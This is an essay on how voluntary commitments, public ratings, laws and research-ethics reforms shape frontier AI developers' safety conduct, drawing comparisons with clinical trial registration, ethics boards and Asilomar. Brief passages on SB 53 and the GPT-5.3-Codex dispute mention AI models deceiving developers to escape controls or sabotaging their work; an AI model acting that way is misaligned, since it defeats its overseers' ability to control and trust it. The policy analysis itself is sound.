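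Still, a conference can change code sharing more easily than how researchers think about harm. Anyone can open a link and see whether the code is there. Authors also benefit from sharing code, because others can build on their work, and papers with code tended to get higher scores from reviewers. Admitting to a serious harm brings no such benefit and may give a reviewer a reason to object. Similarly, developers in the password experiments responded to a specific request whose outcome the client could check.

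Authors' reports need checking even for something as visible as providing code. Reviewers confirmed that code was present in only 71.5% of the submissions whose authors reported providing it, although some reviewers may have overlooked it.

Openness can also conflict with safety. Publishing the code and weights of a dangerous model makes it easier for outsiders to check the results, but also lets them misuse the model. Under the NeurIPS code of ethics, authors should both make their work open to scrutiny and control access to models with a high risk of misuse, but it is up to them how to balance the two.

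### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text. The company worried that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so it published a paper and a small version of the model but withheld the full one. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. During those months, OpenAI and outside partners looked for misuse and studied how convincing people found the text. Some researchers accused the company of exaggerating the danger to get publicity, and complained that they could not check its results.

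Others soon tried to replicate the model. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he had done so and would release his version, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. He accepted the argument that researchers should get used to holding back before a truly dangerous model arrived. In August, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own version of the full-sized model. They had trained it with about $50,000 of cloud computing, and argued that withholding it made little sense when so many others could train one too.

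Staging the release of GPT-2 gave OpenAI about six months before a comparable model was public. When the company released the full model, it said it had found no strong evidence of misuse. This could mean that the delay gave people time to prepare or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous, and we can't tell which from this case alone.

The norm was weak because it depended on the restraint of everyone able to copy the model. Leahy withheld his copy, but the Brown graduates released theirs, and no conference or journal penalised them. Such a norm works better when few people can afford to copy the model, which is more often true of today's largest models.

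Frontier developers kept the idea of gradual access but did not adopt the practice of gradually releasing a model's weights. In 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an online service without publishing its weights, which let it charge customers and cut off those who misused the model. OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities followed the same idea. Other developers, including Meta and several Chinese companies, have published the weights of powerful models, which they cannot take back. OpenAI did the same with two smaller models in August 2025.

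### What companies publish now

The GPT-2 episode also made safety a respectable reason for companies to publish less. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report did not disclose the model's size, training data or training method. The company cited both competition and safety. Either reason could have been enough, and outsiders cannot tell how much each mattered.

Google DeepMind, which had built its reputation partly on published research, later became more secretive too. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and made it harder for staff to get approval to publish. DeepMind said its policy updates preserved its teams' ability to publish. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress,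 but did share its safety research.

A publication embargo can be good for safety, because a paper that explains how to train a more powerful model helps every competitor, including the careless ones. But an embargo does not distinguish methods that are dangerous to share from those that are merely valuable. It can also delay findings that outsiders need, such as the discovery of a fault that a competitor's model probably shares.

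By 2026, frontier developers were reporting on their models' safety mainly in system cards, Risk Reports and posts on their own websites. Readers got this information much sooner than they would have through a conference, where review takes months. However, no independent reviewer could ask for a missing test or make publication depend on it.

An evaluator who only counted a company's papers could miss this change, because the company might publish as many as before while holding back the important ones. The evaluator would learn more by picking the methods that turned out to matter most in the company's products, then checking whether it published them and how long it waited. For safety research, the evaluator could ask staff how many finished papers the company had blocked, and why.

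Conferences keep some indirect influence over companies because researchers want to publish. A former DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that being unable to publish can end a research career. A company that needs these researchers has a reason to let them submit papers, which must follow the conference's rules. But the company still chooses which work to submit, and it is least likely to submit the methods behind its next model.

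## Joint commitments, public ratings and law

Conferences can't make rules for work that companies keep to themselves, but other industry-wide pressure can influence that work, including the decision to release a model. Companies can make joint commitments, outside groups can publish ratings that compare them, and legislatures can impose the same duty on all of them. The consequences for a company that falls short can range from bad publicity to losing a share of its worldwide revenue.

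### The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework

A company is more willing to accept the burden of safety measures if its competitors do too, which is a good reason for companies to make promises jointly. But they need to be able to tell whether the others have kept their word. Many of the 2023 White House commitments were too vague for that. The commitments sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024 included one that anyone could check.

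At the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.ai) agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signers also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below those thresholds.

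Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind published one in the month of the summit. By September, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only one more, from the coding company Magic. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, although xAI's was a draft. By November 2025, twelve of the 20 signers had a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

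So many companies published frameworks just before the deadline that the promise probably led several of them to publish, or at least affected when they did. It can't explain the earliest frameworks. The European Union was also preparing rules that would require frameworks, so some companies might have written one anyway.

Outsiders could easily see which companies had missed the deadline, but missing it had few consequences because the commitments were voluntary and carried no penalty. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found after the deadline that ten of the original sixteen signers had not met every part of the promise, and gave six of them an F. In the summer of 2026, Mistral and Z.ai still had not published a framework.

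Publishing a framework is also little evidence of its quality. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The standard was demanding for a young industry, but a framework combining the best existing commitment on each criterion would have scored 54%, so a company with the median score could have tripled it by copying what other companies had already promised.

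Some companies later weakened their published commitments. In its February 2025 policy, xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards. The August version dropped that commitment and said only that xAI "may" show outside teams unredacted versions of its publications. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework, unlike the second, allowed the company to justify a release partly on the grounds that the model would add little to the risk from competitors' models.

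The Seoul signers had promised to explain such changes publicly. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes by xAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic did explain at length why it dropped its promise to pause, though that promise was much more important than the promise to explain. The Seoul text has no exception for competition, so a company would break its commitment if it knowingly released a model above its own risk threshold because a competitor had done the same.

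### The AI Safety Index

A public rating can cover companies that have made no commitments, because the rater chooses the standard. A company may lose recruits, customers or goodwill with regulators if those people see a bad grade and believe it. A summary of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes the aim as creating "reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades nine companies in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. Institute staff gathered evidence up to 3 June, mostly from public documents but also from a survey that five of the companies answered, and sorted it into 37 indicators across the domains. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew about, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades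 within each domain and then across the six domains.

The table compares the results with the scores in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025). The highest possible score is 4.3.

| Company | Grade, 2026 | Score, 2026 | Score, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.64 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.10 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 1.76 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.06 |
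| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | Not rated |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 1.23 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not rated |

Six of the seven companies with scores in both summers improved. But the 2026 report concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a dangerous threshold. An average score can hide a weakened pledge, because the pledge mainly affects one domain and a company can offset the lost points with better reports in others. The scores from the two summers are also not strictly comparable, because the institute added indicators and changed the panel in between.

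Critics can object that the raters' values shape the scores. The institute acknowledges that reviewers' backgrounds influence their judgements. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 call, organised by the institute, to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. One of the reviewers leads Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) quotes Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, as saying that "voluntary commitments were never going to be enough".

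These views can affect how the institute's staff describe the evidence. Sabina Nong, who led the evidence-gathering, told Krishan that Anthropic would now consider pausing only if its competitors did the same. In fact, Anthropic also commits to a delay if it has a clear lead and can't make a strong case that the risk is contained.

The ranking itself seems less sensitive to the raters' values. Someone who thinks AI is unlikely to cause human extinction might ignore the existential safety domain, where no company got more than a D+. Doing so raises the leading companies' averages but leaves the top four in the same order. Other value judgements could matter more, such as how much to penalise military work, an indicator the institute added in 2026.

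It is harder to tell whether the Index has changed what companies do. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had joined OpenAI in publishing its whistleblowing policy. The Index may have prompted this, but so may a California law on whistleblowing at AI companies that took effect in January. xAI, which had answered earlier surveys, did not answer this one, and any company that expects a bad grade can stop cooperating.

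### Do competitors copy what attracts recruits?

A bad reputation should do the most damage in hiring, because skilled researchers are scarce. Amodei relies on this reasoning when he claims that competitors become interested in a practice once it helps Anthropic recruit. He calls the practice only "X", so nobody can check whether a particular competitor adopted it, and competitors could become interested in a practice without adopting it.

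OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks within eight months of Anthropic, which partly supports him. But the British government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and the largest group of frameworks came out around the Seoul deadline. Government pressure explains this timing at least as well as recruits do.

Many good practices have not spread. If companies readily copied each other's best commitments, the typical framework would score much closer to 54% than to 18%. Of the twelve companies' frameworks, only Anthropic's gave any detail about a senior executive responsible for risk. Anthropic was also the only company in the 2026 Index to publish both its models' system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request) and a full description of how the models should behave. Amodei could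 still be right about the practices that recruits care about, which may not include these.

Support for embedded evaluators spread much faster. Amodei proposed them on 12 September 2026. Three days later, Politico reported that OpenAI was backing a bill in the House of Representatives that would require them, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The summer's hacking incidents and the prospect of legislation explain this better than the influence of recruits, who could hardly have caused it in three days.

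Companies may copy each other's loopholes as well as their precautions. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both added provisions about competitors in 2025, after Anthropic widened its own escape clause. However, all three faced the same commercial pressure, so they may have arrived at these provisions independently.

The companies' recruiters could test Amodei's claim properly by recording why candidates turned down offers, then checking whether the practices those candidates mentioned spread faster than similar practices that nobody mentioned.

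Hiring pressure also depends on recruits judging a company correctly. On 18 November 2026, signers of a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that they accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also criticised Anthropic for dropping its promise to pause. Six days later, they counted more than 1,000 signatures.

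If the signers are right, researchers who join Anthropic for its safety practices may be helping it speed up the race. Competitors would also have a reason to seek a similar reputation rather than make AI safer. But the statement does not refute Amodei's claim, because a company could spread several good practices and still be unsafe. Tegmark signed the statement even though his institute's Index ranks Anthropic first. The two positions are compatible because Anthropic got only a C+, the best grade among nine companies. A ranking can help a researcher choose between employers, but it can't settle whether to work for any of them.

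The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably disagree about what a safe company would do. Anthropic announced its six-week training delay twelve days after the statement. The criticism may have contributed to the delay, but Amodei had been arguing for a slower pace since September. A change in the share of safety researchers who accept Anthropic's job offers would be better evidence that the statement had affected hiring.

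### What the statutes require

A law can impose a duty that a company can't drop when the market changes. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that cover frontier developers.

| Law | Dates | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
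| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar duties on frameworks, report critical incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 | Assess and reduce the gravest risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

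SB 53's strictest duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework, follow it, and explain any important change, which makes part of the Seoul promise legally binding. However, California does not decide how strict the framework should be, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less, or by writing "may" where it used to write "will". Less than eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It gave other reasons, but the law had made it riskier to leave the old promise in writing.

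Vague wording also makes a violation hard to prove. In February 2026 Fortune reported that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company had rated High for cybersecurity. The group argued that under OpenAI's framework this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. Only the attorney general can sue for the fine, so any enforcement would be visible as a court case.

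The duty to report incidents is clearer, and it filled a gap at OpenAI, which told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body. But the duty is narrow. In California a critical incident involves death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developers to escape their controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The Hugging Face hack, the most serious known incident of 2026, caused no known injury, so it would probably count only if the models had used that kind of deception.

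SB 53 also gives some employees protections that the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter asked companies to provide. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. But the protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, and it does not cover disclosures to journalists. It would probably not have covered Coxon, who trained models and published his warning on X.

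The EU can impose much larger fines than California. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, a fine of 3% of revenue is $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for a single violation. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's act by signing a voluntary code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral have signed it, and xAI has signed only its chapter on safety and security. Meta declined, but the act still binds it, so it has to show compliance in some other way. Signers must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on severity.

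European regulators can also see more than the public can. Signers of the code give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office but don't have to publish them in full. Mistral may therefore have a framework that regulators can read, even though it came last in the Index partly because it had published none.

So far, the visible effects of these laws are mostly documents and procedures. For example, Anthropic's compliance framework for the California and EU rules puts a named role in charge of responding to incidents and explains how staff will report them. These procedures could matter a great deal in an emergency, but they are weaker evidence of safer conduct than a delayed launch would be. By December 2026, the EU had been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for only four months.

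### Federal orders, requests and the White House Accord

The US government's most forceful action on AI in 2026 relied on its power over exports rather than on an AI safety law. In June, days after Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. The order was binding, and breaking export controls can be a crime. Anyone could also see immediately whether the model was still available. But an order on national security grounds gives other developers little idea which safety practices they need to improve.

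Later that month, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. The request was not legally binding, but OpenAI had good reason to agree because it had just seen the government take a competitor's model off the market.

Trump also signed an executive order in June. According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, it gives the government access to the most advanced models 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. Executive orders direct federal agencies and can bind a company only where an existing law gives the government that power.

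The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no legal force. Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it on 29 September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that these controls work. An independent outsider is also supposed to check the controls, and a board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

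Washington is considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Until it does, a company that ignores a failed audit risks only its reputation, and only if someone reveals the failure. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone can't change companies' behaviour. She wants companies to be required to fix the faults testers find, and she wants people outside the company to learn of failed checks.

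The accord could still lead to changes, because several signers had promised much less before. The frameworks of OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia contained no commitment to internal audits when Stelling and colleagues scored them. Of the six signers, only OpenAI clearly gave a board committee responsibility for AI safety. Some companies may have had such arrangements without publishing them. An evaluator could ask each signer who its outside auditor is, when the first audit took place, and what it changed as a result.

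## What reforms of research ethics in medicine and biology achieved

The laws and accords that now cover frontier developers are too new to know how well they will work. Medicine and biology have had comparable rules for up to fifty years, and researchers have measured the effects of several. Some changed most people's behavior within months, while others changed very little, even when their requirements were much the same.

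### Journals that refused unregistered trials

A company that tests a drug in ten clinical trials and publishes only the three best can make a useless drug look effective. Registration is meant to prevent this. Before a trial starts, the researchers enter it in a public database and name its primary outcome, the main measure they will use to judge the treatment. Outsiders can then see whether a trial went unpublished or the researchers switched to a more favorable outcome.

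US law had required researchers to register some trials since 1997, and the public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. By mid-2004, according to *Number of Clinical Trial Registrations Increases*, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had registered 95% of the trials it was required to, but drug companies had registered only 66% of theirs. That September, the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would stop considering unregistered trials. From 1 July 2005, researchers had to register new trials before enrolling patients, and they had until 13 September to register trials already under way.

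The number of studies registered at ClinicalTrials.gov rose 73% in under five months, from 13,153 in May 2005 to 22,714 in October (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005, *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*).

The journals' rule was very probably the main cause of the surge, though other things also encouraged registration. Scandals over the painkiller Vioxx and the antidepressant Paxil had drawn attention to hidden trial results. The National Library of Medicine, which runs the registry, had widened the range of trials it accepted in October 2004, and industry associations urged their members to register in January 2005. But these events came months before the surge, and the industry's appeal was not addressed to universities, which had the sharpest rise before the deadline, as Ganguli notes in *A Question of Quality*. Zarin, who ran the registry, said in *National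 registry has grown to near 30,000 studies* that the avalanche began only with the editors' announcement.

The rule was easy to enforce because an editor only had to look for a registration number and reject any paper without one. Researchers need publications for their careers, and companies need them to persuade doctors. The leading journals acted together, so researchers could not take an unregistered trial from one to another.

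Editors were less good at checking what the registry entries contained. Zarin and colleagues found that companies had left the primary outcome blank in 24% of the 2,670 studies they registered between May and October. In 2009 Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues found that fewer than half of 323 published trials had been adequately registered. Among the adequately registered trials, 31% had published outcomes that differed in some way from the registered ones.

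### Why fewer heart trials succeeded after 2000

If registration stops researchers from choosing their best result afterwards, registered trials should find a benefit less often. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by one US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 on, two (8%) did. Researchers had registered all the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

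Twelve of the later trials showed a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had not named a primary outcome in advance, they might have presented one of those benefits as the main result, and the success rate could have looked much as it did before 2000.

This suggests, but does not prove, that registration caused the fall. All the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so the effect of registration cannot be separated from the effects of anything else that changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to add much. The funding institute was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin say that their design does not allow causal conclusions.

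Thirteen of the 25 later trials came out before 2005, so the journals' rule cannot explain their results. Eighteen had started before the registry opened, so their researchers registered them partway through. Registering then could still have constrained researchers who had not yet seen their results, but it is a weaker commitment than naming the outcome before the first patient enrols.

Two other explanations have little support. Kaplan and Irvin found that researchers compared treatments with a placebo about as often in both periods, so the later treatments were not up against more effective alternatives. The choice of outcome also seems to explain little, although many of the earlier trials measured blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery, which may be easier to improve than rates of illness or death. In a rough sort of the trials in Kaplan and Irvin's tables, about half of the earlier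 trials that measured deaths, heart attacks and similar events succeeded (7 of 14), compared with one of the 21 later ones.

Low success rates are also common in very large trials. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, only 33 of 120 such trials (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. Compared with that rate, 8% is low but 57% is suspiciously high. A better test of registration would compare registered and unregistered trials of similar treatments from the same years.

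### A reporting law without fines

Registering a trial makes its existence public, but not its results. Since 2007, US law has required the sponsors of many trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of the last measurement of the primary outcome. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each missing set of results. People disagreed about which trials the law covered until a clarifying rule took effect in 2017.

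DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked all 4,209 trials that were clearly due to report under that rule by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results for 64% of the trials, including 41% on time, and the on-time share had stopped rising in July 2018. The FDA could have collected over $4 billion in fines by then, but DeVito and colleagues found none.

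The law may still have done some good. An earlier study found that 13% of trials reported on time, although it included trials the law did not cover. The FDA (2026) estimated that 29.6% of the studies very likely to fall under the law had no results on the registry, compared with 36% in DeVito and colleagues' count. The two analyses selected trials differently, so the difference may not reflect a real improvement.

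In March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, but it has taken formal action much less often. By late April it had sent 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021 (FDA Law Blog, *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*). FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page lists the eight notices and shows no fine for any of them. In October the agency sent letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo (2026), *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

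Yet sponsors respond quickly when the FDA writes to them about a particular trial. CenterWatch's *FDA should get far more aggressive about clinical trial reporting* describes 58 preliminary warnings, after which sponsors took a median of three weeks to post results. Acceleron, the first company to get a formal notice, submitted its missing results within 24 hours (CenterWatch's *FDA Has Long Way to Go to Correct Trial Reporting Noncompliance*). The FDA chooses which sponsors to warn, so others might respond less readily. Still, these sponsors had missed a legal deadline for work they then did in days or weeks.

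Robert Califf, who led the FDA until January 2025, and three colleagues defended the agency's stepwise warnings as "very effective for those trials receiving notices" (Califf, Cutler and colleagues, 2025, *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*). They add that under 15% of recently registered studies seem to fall under the law, and that the agency must gather evidence that a trial is covered before acting. These are reasonable points, but if warnings work so well, the FDA should send many more. Campaigners petitioned it to send at least 250 a year and to fine sponsors who ignored them. The agency agreed to publish its warnings but refused to commit to fines, citing its discretion (Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*).

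Concealment only partly explains why sponsors fail to report trial results on time. After adjusting for other differences, DeVito and colleagues found that companies had about three times the odds of universities and similar sponsors of reporting on time. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest rate of on-time reporting, at 31%, even though government agencies have no share price to protect. Many sponsors probably had nobody in charge of reporting. An earlier survey, cited in *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*, found that only 35% of academic organisations had a policy on reporting results.

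The journals' rule and the law both required an entry in the same database. Journals refuse to publish an unregistered trial, but a sponsor that breaks the law by reporting nothing usually hears nothing from the FDA, because the agency must first find the trial, establish that the law covers it and open a case.

### A checklist for animal research

Even a journal's requirements achieve little if nobody checks whether authors meet them. Reports of animal experiments often omit details that readers need to judge the experiments, such as whether the researchers assigned animals to treatments at random. In 2010 an expert group published the ARRIVE guidelines, which list what a report should contain. Many journals endorsed them, but reporting barely improved.

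*A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a stronger request would help. The trial, called IICARus, randomly divided 1,689 papers submitted to PLOS ONE in 2015 into two groups. For half the papers, PLOS ONE told authors to complete a checklist showing the page on which they had covered each item. It handled the rest as usual. The journal accepted 672 of the papers, and trained reviewers scored each of these without knowing which group it came from.

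| | Usual handling | Checklist requested |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that fully complied | 0 of 340 | 0 of 332 |
| Median share of relevant items reported | 36.8% | 39.5% |
| Described how the animals were kept | 52.1% | 74.1% |
| Stated whether assignment was random | 29.1% | 41.5% |
| Stated whether those assessing results knew the treatment | 18.8% | 19.2% |

Of the 38 items, only the description of how the animals were kept improved significantly. Authors can add the temperature and the type of food in a minute, and reporting these details does not make an experiment look worse. Random assignment may have improved too, but Hair and colleagues did not test that difference for significance. The trial could also have missed small gains on other items.

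Most authors returned the checklist, but nobody at the journal compared it with the paper, so the request added paperwork and lengthened the median time in the editorial office from six days to nine. Hair and colleagues point to ten Nature journals that required a different checklist when authors first revised their papers. Reporting there improved significantly more than at comparison journals. Authors at that stage were much closer to publication and had more to lose, which may explain the difference, but the journals did not assign the policy at random. The machine learning conferences' checklists can fail in the same way if reviewers don't verify the answers.

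### Ethics review after Tuskegee

Ethics review is meant to stop harmful research before it starts, whereas reporting rules apply after the research is over. The United States made ethics review compulsory because of the scandal over the Tuskegee syphilis study. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service observed hundreds of Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, to see how the disease progressed. The researchers deceived the men about their condition and kept treatment from them, even after penicillin became the standard cure in the 1940s. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the service, began objecting internally in 1966. A panel of doctors reviewed the study in 1969 and let it continue. The study ended only after Buxtun took the story to the press.

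In 1974 Congress passed the National Research Act, which led to a requirement that institutional review boards approve federally funded research on people. The rules came to require each board to include at least one member from outside the institution and one who is not a scientist. A board can refuse a study or demand changes, and the government can suspend an institution's research if its boards fail in their duties. In 2001, after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University, the government suspended nearly all of the university's federally funded research on people for several days.

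Researchers therefore have strong reasons to submit their studies for review. It is much less clear whether review makes participants safer, because nobody measured how often researchers mistreated people before 1974. Other changes may also have affected participants' safety. Since 1966, the Public Health Service had required committee review of the research it funded, a 1962 law had introduced consent rules for drug trials, and the Tuskegee scandal made researchers and their employers fear publicity and lawsuits.

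Later research has not established whether review boards protect participants. Abbott and Grady reviewed 43 studies of American boards in 2011 and found plenty about how boards work and how much they differ, but very little on this question. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government, reported that the responsible agencies had not assessed it either.

Ethics boards vary widely in how they treat the same study. Green, Lowery and colleagues reported in 2006 that when 43 veterans' clinics submitted the same study, one board exempted it from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full one, and one rejected it as too risky. In 2009 government investigators invented a surgical gel and asked three commercial boards to approve a trial of it. Two refused, but the third approved it unanimously. A company with a bad study could also submit it to several boards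 and use whichever one approved it.

Review boards probably make a study like Tuskegee harder to start, because researchers would have to describe their plans to an outsider. But after fifty years, the best evidence for this is still an argument about how review should work.

### Asilomar and recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus could escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they did. About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments they judged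 riskier. The precautions included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The NIH issued similar guidelines in June 1976.

No one has traced an outbreak to these experiments, but that is weak evidence that the precautions worked. Later tests suggested that the danger was much smaller than people had feared, and the NIH began to relax its guidelines within three years. The pause is better evidence that scientists changed their behavior, because they, including some of the letter's signers, gave up experiments they wanted to do. The sacrifice was modest, since they lost only months and could continue with other work.

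The pause held even though the government had no guidelines to enforce yet, probably because the field was small. Few laboratories had the skills and materials, the signers included several of the leading researchers, and a scientist who went ahead would have had trouble hiding it from colleagues. Public funding also helped. Much of the American work depended on NIH grants, and the letter had asked the NIH to set up a committee on the subject, so researchers could guess that their funder would soon take an interest.

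The guidelines mattered more as the field grew. They turned an agreement among colleagues into a condition of funding, so it also applied to scientists who had not attended Asilomar. They did not bind private companies, but many followed them voluntarily. Lawmakers gave scientists and companies a reason to cooperate. Congress debated several bills in 1977, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines compulsory for all laboratories in the city, including private ones.

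Competition soon strained the system. In 1977 a group at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to copy the insulin gene, used carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. Genentech, founded the year before, built its human insulin gene chemically and so avoided restrictions that slowed its academic competitors.

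A later case suggests how much the field's small size had mattered. By 2018 many laboratories could edit human embryos cheaply, and leading scientists had declared it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. He Jiankui, a researcher in China, did so anyway. A Chinese court sent him to prison, but only after the children had been born.

### What carries over to AI companies

Registration is probably the easiest of these reforms to copy. A developer runs many safety tests on a model and decides which ones to describe in its system card, so it can select results as trial researchers once could. It could instead register its dangerous-capability tests before running them, along with the score that would count as crossing a threshold, so that anyone could compare the plan with the system card.

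However, somebody would have to refuse models without a registered plan. Journals cannot do this because developers publish on their own websites. Government departments and large business customers could make registration a condition of purchase, and they could check for an entry as quickly as an editor can. They would need to act together, as the editors did, or a developer could sell to a buyer that didn't require registration. They would also need to read the entries, because many companies left the primary outcome blank in 2005.

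The FDA's experience suggests a cheap way to enforce laws such as California's SB 53. An official could write to each developer that missed a deadline, name the missing document and publish the letter. This would work for a missing framework or incident report, but would help much less in a dispute about a framework's wording, like the one over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex.

Ethics boards are a harder model to adapt. Under federal rules, they should not count the possible long-range effects of applying new knowledge among a study's risks, which would exclude most of the harms people fear from AI. A new kind of board could have a wider remit, but its effects would be even harder to measure than those of medical boards. Medical researchers run thousands of trials a year, while a frontier developer releases a handful of models, so a board could work for a decade without anyone knowing whether it had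 prevented a disaster. If developers could choose and pay their own board, they could look for one that was likely to approve their work.

AI resembles the small field at Asilomar in that few companies can train the most capable models. Unlike the biologists, though, these companies don't depend on research grants. A scientist who paused in 1974 kept a salary and a grant, but a company that pauses may lose customers and investors to a competitor that doesn't. The US government can't pressure AI developers by withdrawing grants, although it can block exports, as it did with Claude Fable 5, or stop buying their products.

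Biologists could also reuse safety evidence more fully than AI developers can. Once tests had shown that a weakened strain of bacteria could not survive outside the laboratory, later experiments could rely on the same strain. AI developers replace their models every few months, and one model's safe record is only partial evidence that a more capable successor is safe. A rule for AI that loosened with experience, as the NIH guidelines did, would first need fresh tests of each new model.

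## Choosing a level for a given safety problem

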